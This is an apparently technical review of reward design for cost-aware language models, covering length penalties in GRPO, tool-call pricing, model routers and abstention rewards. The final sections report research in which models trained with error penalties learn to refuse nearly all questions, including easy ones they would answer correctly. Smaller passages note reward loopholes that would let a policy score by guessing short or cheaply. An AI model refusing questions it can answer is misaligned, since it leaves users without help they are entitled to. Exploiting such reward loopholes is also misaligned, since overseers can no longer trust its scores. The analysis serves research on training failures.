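The formula compares $L_i$ with $p\bar L$, although a fair test of efficiency would compare it with $\bar L$. $p\bar L$ is smaller because the wrong answers contribute no length, an effect Peng and colleagues call the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose two answers out of eight are right, both take 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens. The formula compares both with 1,000 tokens, so their advantage drops from 0.75 to 0.45 even though they are equally long.

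In the example, dilution doesn't change the advantage under ordinary GRPO. The penalty shrinks the reward's distance from the group mean and the standard deviation by the same proportion, so dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of 1.73 with or without the penalty. Dilution therefore matters most in algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation.

The second fault is that the same weight applies to every problem. With the same penalty per token, a correct answer that needs 9,000 tokens keeps only 0.1 points, while a 500-token answer to an easy problem loses just 0.05. Peng and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and leaves padding in answers to easy ones.

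Their remedy compares the length of each correct answer only with those of other correct answers, and multiplies the penalty by *p* so that it shrinks on problems the model rarely solves. On a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, this gave 68.5 percent accuracy over four benchmarks with 4,908 tokens per answer. Training without a penalty gave 68.1 percent with 6,061 tokens, and a plain linear penalty gave 64.6 percent with 4,747 tokens.

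The detailed results do not fit the second fault well. The plain penalty did the most harm on the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where it cut answers from 1,921 tokens to 421 and accuracy from 85.1 to 76.1 percent. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, accuracy fell only from 25.0 to 23.3 percent. The experiments also used GRPO with the plain penalty but a different way of estimating advantages with the remedy, so the penalty's design may not explain the whole improvement.

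He and colleagues also question the idea that harder problems need longer answers. They sampled 64 answers to each question and found that length mattered mainly on questions the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer. On harder questions, long answers failed about as often as short ones. The answers varied in length naturally, so the results don't show how a model would perform if it were trained to use more tokens well.

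Their own method sets the direction of the length term separately for each group of answers. It splits the group into a shorter and a longer half, penalizes length if the shorter half is more accurate, rewards length if the longer half is, and does neither if they tie. For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy was 57.4 percent with 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8 percent and 7,767 tokens after training on correctness alone. The untrained model used 11,078 tokens, so training on correctness alone produced most of the reduction. That training had a 6,144-token cap, which probably acted as a truncation penalty.

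Setting a separate length budget for each problem does not always help. An offline analysis in *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that separate budgets gave GRPO far more to learn from than one budget for all problems. In training, however, a single penalty beat every version with separate budgets on a set of competition problems, reaching 80.3 percent accuracy, though it shortened the reasoning by only 5.9 percent.

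*SmartThinker* (2026) points out that a fixed length weight can also give a right but long answer a negative advantage, so that training discourages it as if it were wrong. This happens most readily on easy questions, because when every answer in a group is right, any with below-average reward has a negative advantage. A lone right answer keeps a positive advantage as long as it outscores the wrong ones. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, describe the reverse error too, in which an ordinary wrong answer receives a positive advantage because other responses in its group hit the length limit and score −1. They clip the advantages so that right answers always have positive ones and wrong answers never do. Compared with GRPO, this and two other changes cut a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 7,263 to 4,656 tokens, while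 accuracy went from 71.3 to 71.1 percent.

### Charging only for correct answers

Han and colleagues tested whether wrong answers should be included in the length reward by training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model twice with the same settings. When only right answers earned the length reward, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 63.3 percent with 2,710 tokens per answer. When all answers earned it, accuracy was 60.2 percent with 4,658 tokens per answer, almost as long as before training.

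They explain that a short wrong answer and a long right one then earn similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten right answers. Their formula supports the first claim. The shortest eligible answer earns 1.19 points for length and the longest 0.05, while correctness earns only 0.9, so a short wrong answer could earn more than a long right one. But that should favour short answers, and the model wrote long ones. Other runs in the same study suggest that chance or the choice of weights played a part. Two runs that rewarded only right answers, with different weights, also ended at 4,482 and 4,547 tokens, longer than the 3,974 tokens of a run with no length reward.

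In a longer comparison, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per group. Right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and a separate weight β set the length term for wrong answers. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500, then average tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8 percent with 5,553 tokens.

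| Length term on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 84.4 / 2,255 |
| None, second run | 87.8 / 2,778 | 67.8 / 970 | 59.6 / 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 65.8 / 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 62.8 / 832 | 61.8 / 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8 / 3,874 | 82.8 / 1,812 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing, all three runs with the term would collapse one time in eight.

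Lee and colleagues propose a two-part mechanism. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a length penalty gives longer wrong answers slightly lower advantages than shorter ones, and this effect adds up over thousands of steps. In a group with only wrong answers, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. They argue that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge.

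The advantages cannot grow without limit. In a group of two, answers with unequal rewards always get advantages of 1 and −1, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed about 3.9. A weaker version of the argument still holds. When every answer is wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels β, just as it cancelled Li and colleagues' brevity weight. In a group of 16, every answer is wrong about 3 percent of the time on a problem that the model solves 20 percent of the time, and about 44 percent of the time on a problem that it solves 5 percent of the time.

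The experiment does not test this mechanism cleanly. As printed, the formula for the three β runs subtracts β(1 − *L*/$L_{\max}$) from wrong answers, which penalizes short ones more than long ones. If the training code matched the formula, those runs encouraged longer wrong answers, and their collapse needs another explanation. A run with the ordinary linear penalty, which did penalize longer wrong answers more, also collapsed. Its accuracy fell from 86.8 percent at step 400 to 68.0 percent, with 561 tokens per answer, at step 1,200. Across the study, Lee and colleagues count collapses in all eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in one of the six others. But the eight appear to include a method whose printed formula gives every wrong answer −1, regardless of length.

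They suggest that the collapse without any penalty on wrong answers happened because the brevity bonus shortened correct answers too much. Their remedy gives the bonus only to correct answers, measures length against a moving average, and reduces the bonus when accuracy falls. Training with this method ended at 88.4 percent accuracy with 2,134 tokens. Accuracy on the fifth and hardest level of problems still fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

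### A plain limit with better optimisation

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have spent too much effort on penalty formulas. It uses truncation, giving zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens, and attributes the usual loss of accuracy to three faults in the optimisation.

The length limit abruptly cuts the reward for many good responses to zero, which makes GRPO's advantages noisier. Like GRPO, the DLER recipe subtracts each group's mean, but it divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch of questions. With GRPO, accuracy on a set of competition problems kept falling. With the batch-wide division, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length.

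Second, the model stopped exploring different lines of reasoning. Training algorithms of this kind limit how much one update can change a token's probability. Only about 1 percent of tokens hit the limit, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of thought. Raising the upper limit let the model keep learning from them.

Third, many groups of 16 responses carried no information. At the start, all 16 responses earned zero on about half of the questions, mainly because they ran over the length limit. Later, all 16 earned a point on nearly 40 percent. DLER discards both kinds of group and samples new questions until the batch is full. With this step, the model quickly shortened its answers and then lengthened them again to use the space it had, whereas a run without it stayed at about 2,000 tokens.

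With all three changes, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters went from 7,747 tokens per answer to 2,405, and its accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, though only from 55.4 to 55.6 percent on AIME 2024. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 77 percent shorter, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8 to 34.4 percent. These comparisons are with the models before training, so some of the improvement may come from additional training on mathematics.

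A 6,000-token limit shortened the answers of a stronger model, the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron, by more than half, but its AIME score fell from 66.4 to 63.5 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data, which they think was too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest changes from training back to the original model, but the answers became somewhat longer.

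### How far the two accounts conflict

Lee and colleagues recommend changing the reward, while the DLER recipe changes the algorithm. Yet truncation already follows the rule that wrong answers should earn nothing for brevity, since they score zero at any length. It also gives right answers no extra reward for being further below the limit. When every answer in a group is right and within the limit, truncation therefore creates no pressure to shorten them. The brevity bonus in Lee and colleagues' second run does create that pressure, and it may have caused the run's collapse.

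DLER's other changes remove the rest of the proposed mechanism. It discards groups in which every answer is wrong, so they cannot push the model towards short responses. Even if such groups remained, a small penalty would have only a small effect because DLER's division is batch-wide. GRPO's division within each group is thus a flaw in both accounts, and DLER's success with truncation is not evidence that applying a length penalty to wrong answers is safe.

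They disagree about how much the penalty's formula matters. Liu and colleagues tried several other length penalties with their DLER recipe and found that each traded accuracy against length and none was clearly better than truncation. They did not test a linear length penalty on wrong answers. Training one model with that penalty, both with and without DLER, would settle much of the disagreement.

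Existing results rule out the strongest form of each claim. He and colleagues' adaptive method often penalises wrong answers for length and uses ordinary GRPO, but it did not collapse. In a group with no right answer, its two halves tie and the length term disappears, so the dangerous groups have no effect. This counts against the claim that any continuous penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse. Better optimisation could not have fixed Li and colleagues' equal sum of correctness and brevity, because that reward scored a short guess higher than a long attempt.

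### Pricing searches and other tool calls

Agents can also spend money by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. If the reward doesn't penalize calls, an agent has no reason to avoid unnecessary ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) compared a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones with a version that subtracted 0.05 points per call from the reward for right answers. The penalty reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 6.83 tool-calling turns to 2.77 without lowering accuracy. It stopped growing at 16 turns, or 0.8 points, so a right answer always earned more than a wrong one.

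Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, made the price depend on how easy the question was. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers in the group, *c* the number of calls in a response and $c_{\min}$ the fewest calls in any right answer. With *q* as the score of the answer, the reward is

$$R = q\left[d + (1 - d)\,e^{-\beta (c - c_{\min})}\right]$$

A response that makes no tool calls is not penalized. With β = 1, a correct answer that makes two unnecessary calls earns 0.35 points if 12 of the 16 responses are correct, but 0.89 points if only two are correct. To find out which questions need no tools, Chen and colleagues blocked tool use in at least two responses per group.

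On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the penalty on calls reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's searches from 3.49 to 1.99 per question. Its F1 score rose from 51.2 to 54.1, so the extra searches had not improved accuracy. On mathematics problems the penalty made little difference, reducing calls from 1.06 to 1.03. Taken literally, the formula has a loophole. A malformed response scores −1, and multiplying that by a number below one brings it closer to zero, so the response would lose less by making more calls.

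Too large a penalty causes the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they set the penalty too high, and Verma's search agent, which made only one query per question, may be another example.

A penalty on tool calls is most likely to discourage useful searches early in training, before the agent can make good use of what it finds. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a search raises the chance of one from 10 to 12 percent. If the penalty applies to every response, searching is worthwhile only when the penalty is below 0.02 points. If it applies only to right answers, the limit is about 0.17, because the agent usually fails and then incurs no penalty. A penalty of 0.05 would therefore stop searches under the first rule before the agent had learned to search well, but not under the second. However, the second rule does not discourage searches on questions the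 agent has no chance of answering correctly.

*LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge. Once a response scores well enough, the method records the smallest number of searches that has led to success and penalizes later responses for any searches beyond that number.

Some tasks require several tool calls, but rewarding an agent for making them can also encourage unnecessary calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards an agent for covering the calls in a reference solution. Each extra call raises the chance of matching one of them, so the paper adds a penalty when the agent makes more than one and a half times the required number of calls. For a task that needs four calls, the agent can make six before the penalty starts. The coverage reward checks a call's function and the names of its inputs, but not their values, so a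 call with the wrong values still earns full credit for coverage.

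## Learned routing between cheap and expensive models

An agent can also spend money by calling another language model. A router reads each query and sends it to one of several models that differ in price and ability. In the running example, the router chooses between a one-cent model that is right 60 percent of the time and a ten-cent model that is right 90 percent. Routing saves money only if the router can tell which queries the cheap model would get right. A router that sends every query to one model is a degenerate policy, and its operator might as well use that model directly.

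Most routers learn from a log in which every model has answered every question. Some predict each model's score and cost on a new question, then choose the model with the highest predicted *q* − *wc*, or the highest predicted score within a budget. Others treat routing as classification, where the label for each question is the cheapest model that answered it correctly. A router trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need such a log, because it tries the models during training.

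### Routers trained by reinforcement learning

Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, trained language models with 3 billion parameters to answer questions by consulting six larger models, with up to four calls per question. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,s$$

Here *q* is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and *s* ranges from 0 for the most expensive calls to 1 for the cheapest. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 0 for a well-formed response and −1 for a malformed one, which also loses the other two terms.

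As written, the formula includes *s* in the reward for wrong answers too. It ranks well-formed responses in the same order as *q* − *wc*, where *c* = 1 − *s* and *w* = α/(1 − α). At α = 0.6, a wrong answer from the cheapest calls earns 0.6 points, more than the 0.4 for a right answer from the most expensive calls.

The table averages the results for the Qwen-based router over four question sets. Cost is in the paper's own units.

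| α | Equivalent *w* | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.0 | 135 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 38.9 | 116 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 27.2 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 25.8 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 22.9 | 6 |

Most of the decline in accuracy comes between α = 0.6 and α = 0.7, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as gradual. This resembles the jump from full effort to guessing in the three-effort example. The reward is probably the cause, since at these weights a large saving adds more to it than a right answer does. Cost scaling may add to the effect. The method compares each response's cost with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the last 1,000 costs, so if the router shifts to cheaper calls and that range narrows, the same saving increases the reward more than before. The paper's main results use α = 0, which removes the cost term.

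The cost term also produced some sensible behaviour. The router began to query a small model first and a larger one only when the first answer was unhelpful.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, gated the cost term on success:

$$R = q\,(K - wC)$$

*K* is a fixed bonus for a correct answer and *C* is the total cost of the calls. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to answer directly or call any of 12 other models, using three values of *w*.

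Spending did not always fall as *w* rose. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the middle value of *w* cut the average cost by a quarter compared with the lowest, but the highest value raised it again by almost half. Qian and colleagues suggest that a severe penalty hurts accuracy, and that training may then change spending unpredictably to recover accuracy. Because there was only one router per value, chance could also explain the pattern.

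Qian and colleagues were more disappointed by how simple the learned strategies were. The router read the query, picked a model and formatted the answer. It did not learn to switch models in response to intermediate results, or to refine an answer across several models. The trained router still used as many as seven models on a single task, so it had not collapsed onto one, whereas two untrained Qwen routers sent more than 75 percent of their calls to GPT-5. Qian and colleagues blame limited exploration during training. Once a safe routine earned a reasonable reward, the router rarely tried anything riskier. The starting model also mattered. A newer Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters kept trying to solve problems itself, even when they trained it to delegate.

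### Overpaying when the budget allows it

A budget is a hard constraint, so it doesn't reward a router for spending less than the limit. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) studied routers that choose the highest-scoring model whose predicted cost fits the budget. On RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. An oracle with access to every outcome, which always picked the cheapest model among those that did best on a query, used GPT-4 for less than 20 percent of queries.

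Lai and colleagues say that a router overpays when it picks a model that does as well as any affordable one, although a cheaper model does equally well. Writing *H* for a tie between models with different costs and *O* for overpayment,

$$\Pr(O) = \Pr(H)\,\Pr(O \mid H)$$

Such ties occurred on 93 to 97 percent of queries in three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, MixInstruct, which grades answers on a continuous scale, near-ties occurred on 14 percent. A question that every model fails also counts as a tie under this definition, and sending it to an expensive model counts as overpayment.

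Small errors in the predicted scores could decide the ties, but errors that favour each model equally often would select the more expensive one only half the time. Lai and colleagues checked this with artificial scores. With symmetric noise, the expensive model won 50.0 to 50.6 percent of the time. When they also gave each model a small fixed bonus that matched its average ability, the figure rose to 68 to 79 percent, depending on the benchmark. Shuffling the bonuses among the models brought it back to about half.

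Trained routers had a similar built-in bonus for the more expensive model. A regression router preferred that model in 97.6 percent of ties, a nearest-neighbour router in 78.8 percent and a pairwise-ranking router in 81.6 percent. Subtracting each model's average score from its predictions reduced all three figures to between 46 and 50 percent. A classification router showed little preference even before any such correction, at 53.0 percent.

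In the running example, a router that cannot tell questions apart predicts 0.90 for the expensive model and 0.60 for the cheap one every time, so it picks the expensive model even when both would be right. Its predictions are correct on average. The fault lies partly in training, which pulls predictions towards each model's average, and partly in a selection rule that ignores price within the budget. Removing the averages altogether does not solve the problem, because they contain information about quality and routers often made more mistakes without them.

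Lai and colleagues' remedy, EquiRouter, learns from pairs of models on the same query. It prefers the model with the better result or, if the results tie, the cheaper one. If $s_i$ is the router's score for the preferred model and $s_j$ its score for the other, the loss for the pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

which shrinks as the preferred model's lead grows. A second loss trains the scores to predict quality.

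EquiRouter needed at least 89, 88, 95 and 78 percent of the best single model's average cost to match that model's accuracy on the four benchmarks, and the best competing router on each needed 98, 99, 97 and 87 percent. (On two of the benchmarks, model size stands in for price.) Removing the preference for cheaper models in ties, which was designed to prevent overpayment, raised EquiRouter's figures by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from ranking the models better. A regression router trained on scores with a cost penalty subtracted did worse and never matched the best single model's accuracy on any benchmark.

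### Collapse caused by the labels

Routers can also collapse onto the cheapest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran 51,689 queries through four Gemma 4 models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. They labelled each query with the cheapest model whose answer earned full marks from an AI judge. They then trained three classifiers on 12,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The smallest model was the label for 79.3 percent of these instructions.

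All three classifiers sent nearly everything to the smallest model. They predicted the label with 79.3 to 79.4 percent accuracy, the same as always choosing that model. Shuffling the labels or replacing the input features with random numbers gave the same result. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the imbalance in the labels fully explains this.

These controls are equally consistent with the features containing little information about which model a query needs, in which case the most common label is the best guess. Garg and Sagtani also trained a classifier that gave rare labels more weight. It recognised 55 percent of the queries that needed the largest model, but only 13 and 9 percent of those that needed the two middle ones. Its average over the four labels was 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Reweighting stopped the collapse but did not make the router much better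 at telling queries apart.

The training objective also penalizes all wrong labels equally, although sending an easy query to a large model wastes money and sending a hard one to a small model produces a wrong answer. A designer could instead use the classifier's probabilities to choose the model with the highest expected *q* − *wc*, which may not be the model with the most likely label.

How much the collapse matters depends on the queries. On Alpaca, the judge gave full marks to 66.4 percent of the smallest model's answers and 72.5 percent of the largest model's, so there was little to gain from a larger model. On medical exam questions, which were not in the training data, the smallest model answered 42.9 percent correctly and the largest 83.3 percent. A router that learned to use the small model for everything would lose most of that gain in accuracy.

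Garg and Sagtani add that errors by the judge make the collapse worse. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, the judge gave full marks to only 58.3 percent of the largest model's answers, though the model chose the right option in 82.1 percent of the answers that could be scored. Labels based on these marks would understate the value of a large model. But the classifiers were trained only on Alpaca, so the errors on MMLU cannot explain their collapse.

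Different labels can push a router the other way. *RouterWorld*, a benchmark by Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026), compares routers on speed instead of price, using seven models with 2 to 235 billion parameters. With complete logs, the label for each query was the fastest model that answered correctly. In a more realistic setting, the log held one randomly chosen model's answer per query, and most of the classifiers learned only from the correct answers. More accurate models therefore supplied more of the labels, and the log didn't record whether a faster model would also have succeeded. The largest model answered 89.1 percent of the test queries correctly, and the smallest 33.2 percent.

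With these incomplete logs, the routers' accuracy rose by an average of 24.7 percentage points, but their efficiency fell sharply. One router, Avenger, chose the largest model every time. It picked the fastest correct model on only 9.1 percent of queries, compared with 32.4 percent when it had complete logs. Monitoring accuracy alone would have missed this decline. Letting routers collect more data through their own choices helped little, because they kept choosing the models they already preferred. A router trained by reinforcement learning, which kept trying alternatives, improved somewhat.

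### When the strongest model might be the cheapest

Sending every query to the same model can be the right choice. Suppose a strong model costs three cents per step and finishes a task in five steps, while a weak one costs one cent per step and needs 20 steps. The strong model then costs 15 cents per task and the weak one costs 20 cents. If the strong model also succeeds at least as often, it is the better choice however heavily the reward weights cost, and there is an economic reason to send every query to it.

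*RouterWorld* makes this argument about multi-step household, shopping and office tasks. Several routers with incomplete logs sent every task to the largest model, Qwen3-235B, and the paper calls this rational because the strongest planner minimises both errors and total time. On the household tasks, Qwen3-235B needed a median of 18 steps, compared with 50 for GPT-OSS-20B.

The paper's timings do not support the broader claim. Qwen3-235B had the longest median time per attempt, at 16.4 seconds, and a success rate of 60 percent. Devstral, a 123-billion-parameter model, took 4.9 seconds and had a success rate of 44 percent. Dividing time by success rate gives roughly 27 seconds per finished task for Qwen3-235B and 11 for Devstral. Always choosing Qwen3-235B gave the highest success rate in the pool of six models. In a pool of three, however, that policy succeeded on 68 percent of tasks, while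 most routers with complete logs succeeded on 75 to 78 percent and picked the fastest successful model more often. The collapse onto one model in the pool of three therefore came from the missing data and was not the best available policy.

### Why the hardest queries may not be worth the money

A router may also have good reason to keep the hardest questions away from its best model. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, explain this with a standard model of test scores. A model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability σ(θ − *d*), where σ is the logistic function. Sending the question to a strong model instead of a weak one therefore raises the chance of success by

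$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}} - d) - \sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}} - d)$$

The expensive model is most useful on questions of intermediate difficulty, because both models usually solve the easiest questions and fail the hardest. If the expensive model has an ability of 2 and the cheap one an ability of 0, using the expensive model raises the chance of solving a question by 4 percentage points at a difficulty of −3, 46 points at 1 and 4 points at 5. In a test with a weak and a strong model, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the strong model received the second-hardest fifth of queries than when it received the hardest fifth.

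The reward *q* − *wc* also favours using the expensive model where answers are short, because every right answer earns the same but long answers cost more. Sending that model the fifth of queries with the shortest answers gave an accuracy only 1.6 points below that from sending it the hardest fifth, at 1.5 percent of the price. Wang and colleagues call this accuracy hacking, but if the designers value all right answers equally, it is the trade-off they asked for. Wang and colleagues also argue that users would want the stronger model to attempt even a hopeless question, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement. Lai and colleagues score such cases the opposite way.

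A gated reward such as xRouter's changes which questions are worth the expensive model. If the running example also includes hard questions, which the cheap model solves 5 percent of the time and the expensive model 20 percent, the two kinds of reward favor opposite choices. Under *q* − *wc* with *w* = 0.03 for each cent spent, the expensive model's nine extra cents lower the reward by 0.27. The expensive model is therefore worth using on ordinary questions, where it adds 0.30 to *q* on average, but not on hard ones, where it adds 0.15. Under *q*(1 − *wC*) with *w* = 0.05, the average reward on ordinary questions is 0.57 with the cheap model and 0.45 with the expensive one, while on hard questions it is about 0.05 and 0.10. The choices reverse because a gated reward subtracts nothing for the cost of failed attempts.

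### Commercial routers against random choice

Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs also audited six commercial routers in 14 settings, using 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. They compared each router with one that chose randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, with the odds set to match the commercial router's average cost. The commercial routers were 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points less accurate than the random one, and only the router that had learned from the audit's own training data came within the margin of error. The result held when the random router could use only models available to the commercial router it was compared with.

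The commercial routers' choices depended little on query difficulty, and several routers tended to send queries with long answers to cheaper models. A reward based on cost and accuracy can explain both patterns, but it cannot explain doing worse than random choice, since a router that maximised such a reward would do at least as well. Wang and colleagues think the list of available models is the more likely cause. Most of the routers spread queries over many models that were worse value than a mixture of two others. Even with perfect knowledge of each query's difficulty, a router with two well-chosen models came within one percentage point of the best router with any number of models.

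Wang and colleagues' router chose between the same two models as the random one. It sent harder queries to the stronger model but was no more accurate than random choice. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 overall and cost 96 percent less, so even good routing could gain little. The audit used benchmark questions with one answer from each model. A router could help more on real traffic if the gap between the models were larger there.

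## Policies that learn to abstain or refuse

The system in the running example can also decline to answer. Declining uses almost no resources and cannot produce a wrong answer, so it is often the right choice when the system is unsure, but a policy that declines every question is useless.

### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns zero. If an answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

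$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, the expected reward for answering is positive exactly when the chance of being right, *p*, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is known as Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and about 0.82 when λ = 4.5. With λ = 4.5, an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right loses 0.1 points on average, and one with a 90 percent chance gains 0.45.

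Most tests of language models set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit. Under the grading used by the nine, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing one scores an average of 0.003 points when λ = 0 and −0.99 points when λ = 1.

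A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who train for high benchmark scores will encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests for false statements would change this while the main benchmarks reward guesses. They want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in each question's instructions. For a confidence target *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is Chow's formula solved for λ. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) If the instructions don't state the target, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty. Stating the target lets a single model adapt and do best under every penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call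 scoring with a stated penalty an open rubric.

The proposal concerns evaluation, but other researchers have used the same scoring as a training reward.

### How training can lead to refusing everything

Chow's threshold describes the best policy, which training may not reach. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) simulates a model whose answers would be correct 90 percent of the time on the easy half of its questions and 20 percent of the time on the hard half. With λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. Answering only the easy questions would earn an average of 0.225 points across all questions, while answering everything would lose 1.475.

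Now suppose that the model has a general tendency to answer, *v*, which is the same for every question, and that it answers with probability σ(*v*), where σ is the logistic function. Its average reward is −1.475 σ(*v*), and the gradient is

$$-1.475\;\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)$$

Training therefore lowers *v*, and the model answers fewer questions, both easy and hard. In the full analysis, the model also has a signal of its own confidence, which could let it keep answering the easy questions. But at first the signal only weakly separates easy questions from hard ones, and the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones.

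The factor σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. At the lower rate, training samples contain so few answers that they provide almost no evidence that answering easy questions earns points. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from well below zero towards zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps. The reward curve looks like steady improvement, so developers also need to track coverage.

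The usual KL penalty doesn't prevent this. For the choice between answering and abstaining, the gradient of the penalty is

$$\beta\,\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,(v - v_0)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and $v_0$ is the original model's tendency to answer. The same vanishing factor appears, so the pull back towards the original model fades along with the reward gradient. Suppose that the original model answers 88 percent of questions and β = 0.001. When the answer rate has fallen to one in a thousand, the push from the reward is still about 166 times as strong as the pull from the penalty. If *v* were the only parameter, the two would balance at about −1,473, where the model practically never answers.

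The KL penalty is weak because it averages over the trained model's behaviour. A model that always abstains is penalised only for abstaining more often than the original did, which in this example comes to 2.12β, or 0.002 points at β = 0.001. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the original model's behaviour, would make the penalty for total abstention infinite, and its pull towards answering would not fade as answers became rarer. At the same β, however, the reversed penalty would keep the answer rate at only about 0.06 percent.

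Che and colleagues identify three conditions necessary for this collapse. Answering everything must lose points on average, different questions must share a limited signal that controls whether the model answers, and abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training. If every question had its own *v*, training would raise it for easy questions and lower it for hard ones. The collapse is a training failure rather than specification gaming, because answering only the easy questions would score higher than refusing everything, which earns zero points.

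### How group normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO adds a second problem, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ when only one response in a group answers, just as it cancelled Li and colleagues' brevity weight. If one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, the answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whether λ is 1 or 9. In groups with at most one answer, training therefore acts as if λ were 1, and the threshold becomes 0.5.

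Suppose the designers chose λ = 4.5 and the model has a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly. Answering loses 0.65 points on average under their rule, but when only one response in a group answers, its average advantage is 1.06, so training encourages it. When several responses in the group answer, the penalty matters again and training discourages answering. The answer rate for such a question can settle where these effects balance, at roughly one divided by the group size. The number of sampled responses therefore determines how often the model gives answers the designers wanted it to withhold.

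Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, preserves λ but can still collapse into refusing everything. Discarding groups with identical rewards, as the DLER recipe for shorter reasoning does, doesn't help either. Che and colleagues proved that discarding them doesn't change the reward's expected effect per sampled response, although it weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

### The experiments at two sizes

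To see whether whole language models collapse in this way, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions. Eighty percent of the training questions were hard, meaning the model answered them correctly 15 to 35 percent of the time. The rest were easy, and the model answered them correctly at least 90 percent of the time. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. The training algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation could not have caused a collapse.

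The smaller model almost entirely stopped answering in all three runs. On 500 easy questions held out from training, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, and was below 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was almost zero.

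A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty and everything else the same. The median probability of answering easy questions then stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the losses on hard questions had caused the refusals on easy ones.

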